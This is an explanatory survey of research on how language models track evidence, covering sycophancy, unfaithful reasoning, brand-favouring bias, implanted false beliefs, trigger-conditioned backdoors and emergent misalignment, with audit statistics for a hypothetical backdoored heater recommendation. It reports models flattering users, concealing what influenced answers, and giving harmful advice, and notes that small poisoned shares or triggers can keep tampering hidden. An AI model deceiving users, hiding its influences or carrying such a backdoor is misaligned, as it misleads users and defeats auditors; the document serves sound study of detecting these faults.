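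Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of answers that Anthropic had collected for training, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers more highly and trusted them more. Training on user satisfaction would therefore tend to reinforce flattery.

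In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

Developers can reduce models' tendency to agree with users once they measure it. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which the user's stated opinion had no bearing on the correct answer, and the models then followed users' opinions less often. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that on its own test designed to provoke flattery, flattering replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. A model may still give way when a user keeps objecting.

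### Which distortions better models lose

Newer models repeat popular misconceptions less often, and targeted training has reduced flattery. In both cases, developers had a standard to train towards. They could label as false the myth that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and they could check whether an answer changed with the user's opinion.

The slant associated with state media has not shrunk in the same way. In comparisons by Waight and colleagues, a model judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, the larger model of the same generation. Good Authority reports a later audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, which found that local-language answers were still more favourable to those in power in countries with less media freedom.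 A more capable model may learn more accurately what people usually write in each language, including what a government requires them to write.

Developers could hide the difference between a model's answers in different languages by translating every question into English first. Waight and colleagues warn that this would not remove the influence of powerful institutions on the corpus.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country various disputed territories belonged to. The models' answers agreed more across languages when they retrieved state media articles from every country claiming a territory than when they retrieved only articles from the country whose language the question used. But the answers based on every claimant's state media also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers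 used as the standard of fact. Wikipedia is open to dispute on such questions, so a developer would need a better standard to train a model to favour the accurate account.

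## Do models change their answers when the evidence in front of them changes?

An auditor can test whether a model tracks the evidence by asking it the same question twice with only one thing changed. The two versions form a matched pair, and the test doesn't require the auditor to settle every disputed fact.

For the Veltrane heater, one pair reverses the evidence in the file that the model receives, and another replaces Veltrane's name with a rival's. If *p*(*e*, *b*) is the model's probability that the product is safe, given evidence *e* and beneficiary *b*, then averaging over *n* questions gives

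$$
S_{\text{evidence}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i(e^{+},b)-p_i(e^{-},b)\big],\qquad S_{\text{interest}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i(e,b)-p_i(e,b')\big]
$$

Here *e*⁺ is favourable evidence, *e*⁻ is the reverse, and *b*′ is the rival. Evidence sensitivity should be high and interest sensitivity close to zero.

In an invented example for one question, reversing the evidence moves the probability from 0.80 to 0.25, and swapping the name moves it from 0.80 to 0.60. The evidence sensitivity is 0.55, so the model uses the file, though 0.80 and 0.25 could both be wrong. The interest sensitivity is 0.20, so the name affects the answer too. This doesn't show that anyone planted a preference for Veltrane, because the model may have read bad reviews of the rival. As with KL divergence, an average over many questions can hide a narrow bias.

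An invented rival would have no reviews, but a test for loyalty to a real company has to name that company. One solution is to ask a question whose answer can't depend on the company.

### Name swaps with real companies

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied the company. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower, on average, when the company was Anthropic, its own developer. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

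A model might have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects. To rule this out, the researchers also asked whether any company would reach human-level AI through language models, and mentioned one company only as a tag in a quoted post. Opus 4.7's answer was still about 3 points more favourable when the tag was Anthropic's. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

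A model can also favour a company through its choice of evidence. In another test, a user had to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid offer, and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful. It did so in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so checking the citation would not reveal the bias. None of these results indicates that Anthropic intended the bias.

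### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Older experiments gave conflicting results on whether models respond to new evidence. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced correct names in passages with wrong ones, and models kept their learned answer about 47 percent of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues later found that models followed fluent, false passages about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the passages, because text with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models.

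Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, many of them about films and books. Each prompt included one sentence asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered, obscure facts | After the model had answered, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
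| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The models often didn't know the right answer even without the sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 52 percent of the questions right without it. But knowing the answer made little difference to whether it switched. When the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it still switched on 93 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 95 percent of the others.

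These commercial models usually accept a claim given without support, unless they are instructed not to. Models from 2021 often gave the answer they had learned in training instead. The instruction in this test also warned that the document might contain errors, which probably made the models less likely to accept its claims.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that telling GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge protected it much less. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent when the supplied passage agreed with what it had learned, but 33.7 percent when a plausible passage contradicted it. With an implausible passage, accuracy was 71.8 percent. The passages were longer and more realistic than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, and the questions came from collections where more than one answer was defensible.

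A model that repeats whatever it reads would have very high evidence sensitivity. To find out whether a model weighs evidence, a tester has to vary the quality of the evidence as well as which answer it supports.

### Do models weigh their sources?

In an early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan and colleagues gave models a contested question and two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no", then recorded which side the answer took. A page's relevance to the question mattered most. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. When models were asked directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, their replies had little correlation with the paragraphs their answers sided with.

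Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in newer models. They wrote scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and they then swapped the two records. A model that always sided with the source with the better record would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. They also varied whether the reports came from independent observations and the order in which the reports appeared, though order should not matter.

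| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records, in points | Effect of independence | Size of order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |

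All six models could say which source had the better record, but some hardly used the records when choosing which source to believe. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct. Still, on a question with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin flip, so ignoring the records is hard to defend.

A low score doesn't prove that a model can't use a kind of evidence. GPT-6 Sol scored near zero for independence in the main test, but the effect was 42.3 points in another test, which compared two people relaying the same observation with two people relaying separate ones. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding a summary of the evidence and a rule for weighing it raised the effect of source records from 1.0 to 64.4 points.

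Independence matters because copies add no evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, three independent reports that agree would make their answer about 86 percent likely:

$$
\frac{0.65^3}{0.65^3+0.35^3}\approx 0.865
$$

Three copies of one report leave the probability at 65 percent. Developers often tell models to count each source once, but Shao and colleagues found that how much this helps depends on how the model handled the reports without the instruction.

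*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on 13 open models in which repeating a claim could reverse the models' preference for the more credible source. Someone who publishes the same false claim on many sites could exploit this. Removing the copies is difficult because, according to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), standard similarity measures rate independent reports of an event as almost as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report.

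Models can also give weight to numbers that can't be right. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had models estimate a figure from a workplace chat in which sources disagreed. One analyst reported a customer retention rate based on 2,400 people, with a margin of error spanning only 0.06 percentage points. For a rate of 75 percent, the correct span is about

$$
2\times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{2{,}400}}\approx 3.5\ \text{points}
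$$

Spotting the mistake therefore requires using the sample size. Claude Opus 4.5 caught it every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the chat, the model questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 15 percent of cases, and it still endorsed the analyst in 65 percent of those. Across six models and three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones.

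Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the estimate followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the analyst. Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. When a prompt told it to verify whether the numbers were consistent, its scores fell to 0.43 and 0.63, so it became much more sceptical of the impossible figures than of the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompts to check the statistics produce only blanket scepticism therefore seems too harsh for this model.

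*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. When that figure rose from 20 to 90 percent, the rate of deferring to the answer rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent for a Gemma model and from 2.6 to 20.3 percent for a Claude model. Trusting a reliable source more is reasonable, but the stated reliability may be only a claim in the prompt, which anyone who can edit the prompt can change.

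### Comparing the change with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence *E* should change the probability of a hypothesis *H*:

$$
P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}
$$

It is often easier to use with odds:

$$
\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}
$$

Suppose Veltrane's heater was as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone looked at the file. If a clean report is four times as likely for a safe heater as for an unsafe one, the odds that the heater is safe become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If a recall notice is three times as likely for an unsafe heater as for a safe one, the odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. The invented model's response to the evidence would then be exactly right. But swapping the name moved its odds from 4 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, and a name unrelated to safety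 shouldn't change them.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the belief changes that Bayes' theorem requires and the changes that models made. Larger and more capable models had higher correlations. Correlation is a lenient standard, because a model that always changed its beliefs by half the required amount would still have a perfect correlation.

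Filbry, Melo and Gal (October 2026) reported in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models still generally violate the rule when they update within a conversation. They were more hopeful about models with suitable tools, which could already make complex updates. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

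The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect the final probability, but in models it often does. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant over several rounds. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Models still departed from the rule when the prompt told them to follow it.

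A model can also obey Bayes' rule and still be biased. If someone trained it to treat recall notices as weak evidence whenever they concern Veltrane, its probabilities could be consistent with one another and favour the company. The name swap would reveal this bias, but a consistency test might not.

### Yielding to a user who insists

A user who repeats an objection without giving a reason adds almost no evidence, but models sometimes change their answers anyway. Preference training can encourage this.

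*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's claim that it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the solution in 96.5 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5 percent. Some failures may have occurred because the model couldn't solve the problem. But the commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time even on problems they had solved themselves, with rates ranging from 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

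How often models change their answers depends heavily on what the user says. In a test of models working as agents, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15 to 34 percent. Wrong suggestions can be more damaging when they come with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions cut models' performance by 34 percent when accompanied by a justification written by another model, compared with 11 and 7 percent when presented in two other ways.

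Models that resist one kind of pressure may not resist another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 trials. How the models ranked when a user asserted the opposite answer barely predicted how they ranked when the user only expressed doubt.

A model that never changes its answers isn't tracking evidence either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates two rates: how often a model abandons correct answers under pressure without new information, and how often it corrects wrong answers when given relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answers would score zero on both. The paper warns that training a model not to yield can also make it worse at correcting itself.

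### Are the reasons a model gives the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor might look there for hidden influences. Researchers test whether the reasoning reveals such influences by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert chose option B. They then examine cases where the hint makes the model switch to B. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has probably left out something that changed the answer.

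*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. Some newer models mention hints much more often in their reasoning, but a user who saw only their answers would seldom learn about the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent.

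These rates depend on how researchers score the texts. Two scoring methods in *Lie to Me* gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent for the same material. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to a sound argument, which the model then sets out in full.

Recent models often ignore planted hints, which makes tests that use them less informative. Betley and colleagues instead used outcomes that models seem to favour. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that a bet depended on the answer. Money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million,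 wrote that it would ignore the bet, and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million.

The researchers alternated which side helped the good cause. If *q* is the share of estimates that landed on the good side, the bias is

$$
\text{bias}=2(q-0.5)
$$

About 90 percent of the estimates from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped the good cause, giving each model a score of about 0.8. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. Gemini and Qwen models often wrote that they were taking the bet into account, while Claude models often claimed to be giving an honest estimate. The researchers mostly saw summaries of Claude's reasoning, but the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 was even less open about the bias. The bet is artificial, and adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service often greatly reduced the effect.

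This matters for catching concealed influence because nothing in a single answer need look wrong. Thirty-six million spots is a reasonable estimate, and a model that favoured Veltrane could give a reasonable-sounding argument for the heater's safety. An auditor has to compare many answers. Suppose the model replies only "safe" or "unsafe", and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the two rates of "safe" are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed for each name is about

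$$
n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

Detecting a difference between 80 and 60 percent would take about 80 conversations per name, while detecting one between 50 and 47 percent would take more than 4,300. If the bias depends on a trigger, the comparison will not reveal it unless both prompts in each pair contain the trigger.

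## Can a model be made to believe one falsehood without the rest showing it?

Matched pairs reveal a bias only if the auditor already suspects which topic is affected. One hopeful argument is that the auditor may not need that suspicion, because facts are connected. A model trained to deny one fact would have to either contradict itself on related questions or get many of them wrong too.

### The argument from connected facts

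The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Suppose someone trains a model to give the year as 1979. The model has also learned that Gorbachev came to power in 1985, that Reagan called on him in West Berlin in 1987 to tear down the wall, and that Germany reunified less than a year after the wall fell. If the training leaves these facts unchanged, anyone can find a contradiction in the model's answers. If the training changes them to fit the false date, the model will be wrong about Reagan, Gorbachev and reunification, and a tester could notice without asking when the wall fell.

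The more connections a fact has, the likelier such a discovery becomes. Suppose a tester draws 500 questions at random from a collection of 10,000. Each question has a 5 percent chance of coming up. If *n* of them depend on the false date and the model gets them all wrong, the chance of seeing at least one of these errors is about

$$
1-0.95^{\,n}
$$

The chance of at least one error is 64 percent with 20 dependent questions, but 5 percent with only one. Even if an error appears, the tester might take it for an ordinary mistake.

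The argument is therefore weaker for obscure facts. The recall of the Veltrane heater is connected to some fire reports, an entry in the regulator's records and perhaps a lawsuit, but to little else. The argument also assumes the model maintains the falsehood with everyone who asks.

### Implanting a false fact

Researchers have tested how far a planted falsehood spreads. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in April 2025. One model writes many invented news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the falsehood as true, and the researchers then train another model on them.

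In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. To measure how deeply the model believed a fact, they tested whether it used the fact in other tasks, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about baking directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The model usually applied implanted facts in tasks like these. A false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

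The researchers then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned the claim when they had only stated it in a system prompt, but after document training it usually kept asserting the claim and often tried to persuade the second model.

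How well a falsehood survived depended on its plausibility. The last column of the table shows the results of a separate test, on a smaller model, of whether a probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
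| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Claim against basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some collapsed | Yes |

The gravity model behaved as the argument from connected facts predicts. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called the law false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Almost nothing in the training data contradicted the recent events, and the original model already treated many of them as plausible, so the success in implanting them is better evidence that training can fill a gap in a model's knowledge than that it can override existing knowledge.

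Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways to make it think longer and more critically. None consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

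### What the probes could tell apart

A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. An auditor relying on it would have been wrong about all but the most blatant claims.

Slocum and colleagues trained the stricter probe in the table to find any direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, added 20 subjects they had left alone, trained the probe on all the subjects but one, and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts were a control, since without them the probe might have learned only to recognise material from invented documents.

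This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it was trained on other falsehoods that the researchers had labelled. Someone auditing a downloaded model would not have these labelled examples. The difference the probe detected may also have little to do with disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on those words.

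*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, so the main problem is measurement. The gravity model supports this view, because it "believed" the law on some tasks but not others.

### Damage around an implanted fact

Implanting a fact can disturb knowledge that has no logical connection to it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real. The fictional ones included Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. If *p*(*e*) is the model's probability that *e* is real, its sense of reality is

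$$
\text{separation}=\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{real}}p(e)-\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{fictional}}p(e)
$$

A score of 1 means the model distinguishes them perfectly, and 0 means it can't distinguish them at all. Models with a single implanted falsehood lost much of this ability, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed. A tester could therefore discover that something was wrong without knowing which fact was false, but would have to test this ability specifically.

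Training on synthetic documents has more obvious side effects in some models. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that one open model from OpenAI ended 2 to 10 percent of its answers in gibberish, while another company's model almost never did. It also describes models that recalled the implanted fact when asked about it directly but ignored it when working on a task. Direct questions can therefore overstate how much a falsehood has changed a model's behavior.

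In other experiments the change spread from statements to behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on texts that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The texts contained no demonstrations, but training on them raised or lowered how often the models exploited such flaws. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from politics, but still changed results on a test for gender bias.

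### Emergent misalignment

The effects of training on harmful conduct can spread much further. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no comment on its flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected, but it also advised a user who had had enough of her husband to hire a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

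The test used eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before the training | 0% |
| GPT-4o after it | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 after it | about 50% |
| Weaker models after it | almost none |

The researchers selected the questions, so these figures don't measure how often the effect occurs in everyday use. Still, general damage from fine-tuning doesn't easily explain them, because models trained in a similar way on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as to teach a class. Based on these controls, Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the apparent intent behind the code, and not just its content, causes the wider change.

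Another control used models trained to comply with harmful requests. They complied, but did not become malicious on unrelated questions. The insecure-code models did become malicious on unrelated questions, but mostly went on refusing harmful requests, so they could have passed a safety test that only counted refusals. Such a test would detect many of ToxScreen's backdoors, because they weakened refusals.

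Other researchers produced the effect with narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice, at rates of up to 40 percent. False assurances that the Veltrane heater is safe resemble this advice. Training a model only on such assurances might make it give harmful advice on many subjects, which would attract attention.

### Why the change spreads

The leading explanation is that many kinds of bad conduct share internal features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found several features associated with malicious characters, and one they call the "toxic persona" controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Its activity could also predict whether a model would become misaligned in this way. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens the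 feature, which then affects answers about marriage or politics.

Some other features weaken at the same time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that raising the activity of these weakened features restored good behaviour. But many of them, when lowered in the original model, did little to make it misbehave, so the loss of helpful features may be only part of the cause.

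If the features are shared, a purely narrow change should be hard to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training process for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well with less harm elsewhere. They found no strong example. This doesn't prove that none exists, and all their runs used the kind of data known to cause such harm.

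The effect is also easier to prevent or reverse than these results might suggest. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Betley and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, and reported that the wider misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code was insecure. Someone who plants a backdoor with a small share of poisoned examples might therefore avoid this side effect.

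Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The rates in the table are better read as evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread than as stable properties of the models.

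### Changes confined to a condition

Betley and colleagues also trained models that became broadly misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Their 2026 article doesn't give rates for this version. Still, the result makes emergent misalignment a much less reliable warning sign, because the side effects that might have exposed the training can stay hidden when the trigger is absent.

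Lamerton and Roger's loyal models also answered ordinary prompts almost as the original models did, with a KL divergence below 0.006 nats. Chinese models that refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square likewise remain capable at most other work, though CrowdStrike's results suggest that such restrictions may affect unrelated programming tasks. A less targeted change can affect much more of a model's behavior, as xAI found when instructions to be blunt and engaging contributed to Grok's antisemitic replies.

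Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model's beliefs can depend on a tag in its prompt. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They then put facts the model had never seen into the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To pass, the model had to use the fact, for example when estimating the elevation of Canada's capital, without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

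The original model passed 9 percent of simple questions. It passed 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences, the trained model did nearly as well as models that had learned the same fact from thousands of documents, but it abandoned the fact more often when challenged.

Unlike those models, it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. When the tag contained no fact, it believed the falsehoods no more than the original model did. But some other training runs made the model believe a fact even when the tag was absent.

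This is the best evidence that a change of belief can stay confined. But the tag stated the falsehood in plain words, so anyone who read the prompt would have seen it. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

### Altered belief and altered speech

Someone who says the Berlin Wall fell in 1979 may be mistaken or lying, but only a mistaken person will be puzzled that Reagan called for it to be torn down in 1987. A similar distinction applies to language models. If training has changed what a model believes, meaning that the falsehood guides its reasoning, the error can show up in any task that depends on the fact. But if training has changed only what the model says under a certain condition, the model still knows the truth and answers correctly when that condition is absent.

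Sutradhar and Roger looked for this difference inside their models with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the model into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared often when it read a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones, which suggests that it was not internally representing what it wrote as false. The absence of a few words is weak evidence of belief, though, and the researchers don't claim that the model believed the facts about its own situation.

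The two changes can easily look alike. Sutradhar and Roger next rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the tag, in both its answers and its reasoning. It then named the tag less often, but they warn that the reward may have taught it only to stop mentioning its source. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model could hold an implanted falsehood and also lie about it, so an investigator has to test for belief rather than assume it from the training.

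The table sets out what a tester could expect if someone changed the date of the wall.

| What the training changed | Ordinary questions | Questions that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, everywhere | Wrong dates, or contradictions about Reagan and Gorbachev | The same |
| Belief, under a condition | Correct answers | A false history that may hang together |
| Speech, under a condition | Correct answers | The false date, with the true one perhaps still readable in the activations |

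Checking connected facts therefore works best for detecting a false belief that is always present and contradicts much of what the model knows. It is little help when the falsehood is always present but concerns an obscure product. If the change appears only under a certain condition, checking connected facts is almost no help to a tester who doesn't know that condition, whether the change affects what the model believes or what it says.

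Follow-up questions can still help the person who receives the false answer. A hospital buyer whose form activates the Veltrane backdoor could ask why the regulator's list includes the heater, or what caused the fires. A model trained to produce one reassuring sentence may then contradict it. But the buyer has to be suspicious enough to ask, and a more capable model may give further answers that are consistent with the false one.

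### Does stronger reasoning help or hinder concealment?

In the experiments, models more often used reasoning to defend a planted falsehood than to find contradictions that could expose it. Sutradhar and Roger's model made up authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their existing beliefs. They also found that implanting falsehoods worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

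Sutradhar and Roger caution that false beliefs could still be harder to implant in more capable models, which have stronger prior knowledge and may be better at detecting conflicts with it. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters and leave the question to future work. The emergent misalignment results give some support to the idea that tampering is more visible in more capable models, since the strongest models tested gave harmful answers most often.

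When a model changes what it says under a certain condition, better reasoning probably helps it hide the change. It has no false belief to reconcile with the rest of its knowledge, so it only has to recognise when the condition applies and stay consistent throughout a conversation. Stronger models should do both better. Written reasoning might reveal the deception, as it did with one of Anthropic's saboteur models, but models often leave what influenced them out of it.

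No published experiment settles this question for the leading models. One useful test would implant a falsehood that conflicts with many other facts, such as that the Berlin Wall fell in 1979, in a model that can reason for tens of thousands of tokens, and reward the model for finding contradictions in its own knowledge. If it still defended the false date, the argument that connected facts expose a falsehood would have failed on the kind of fact where it should be strongest.
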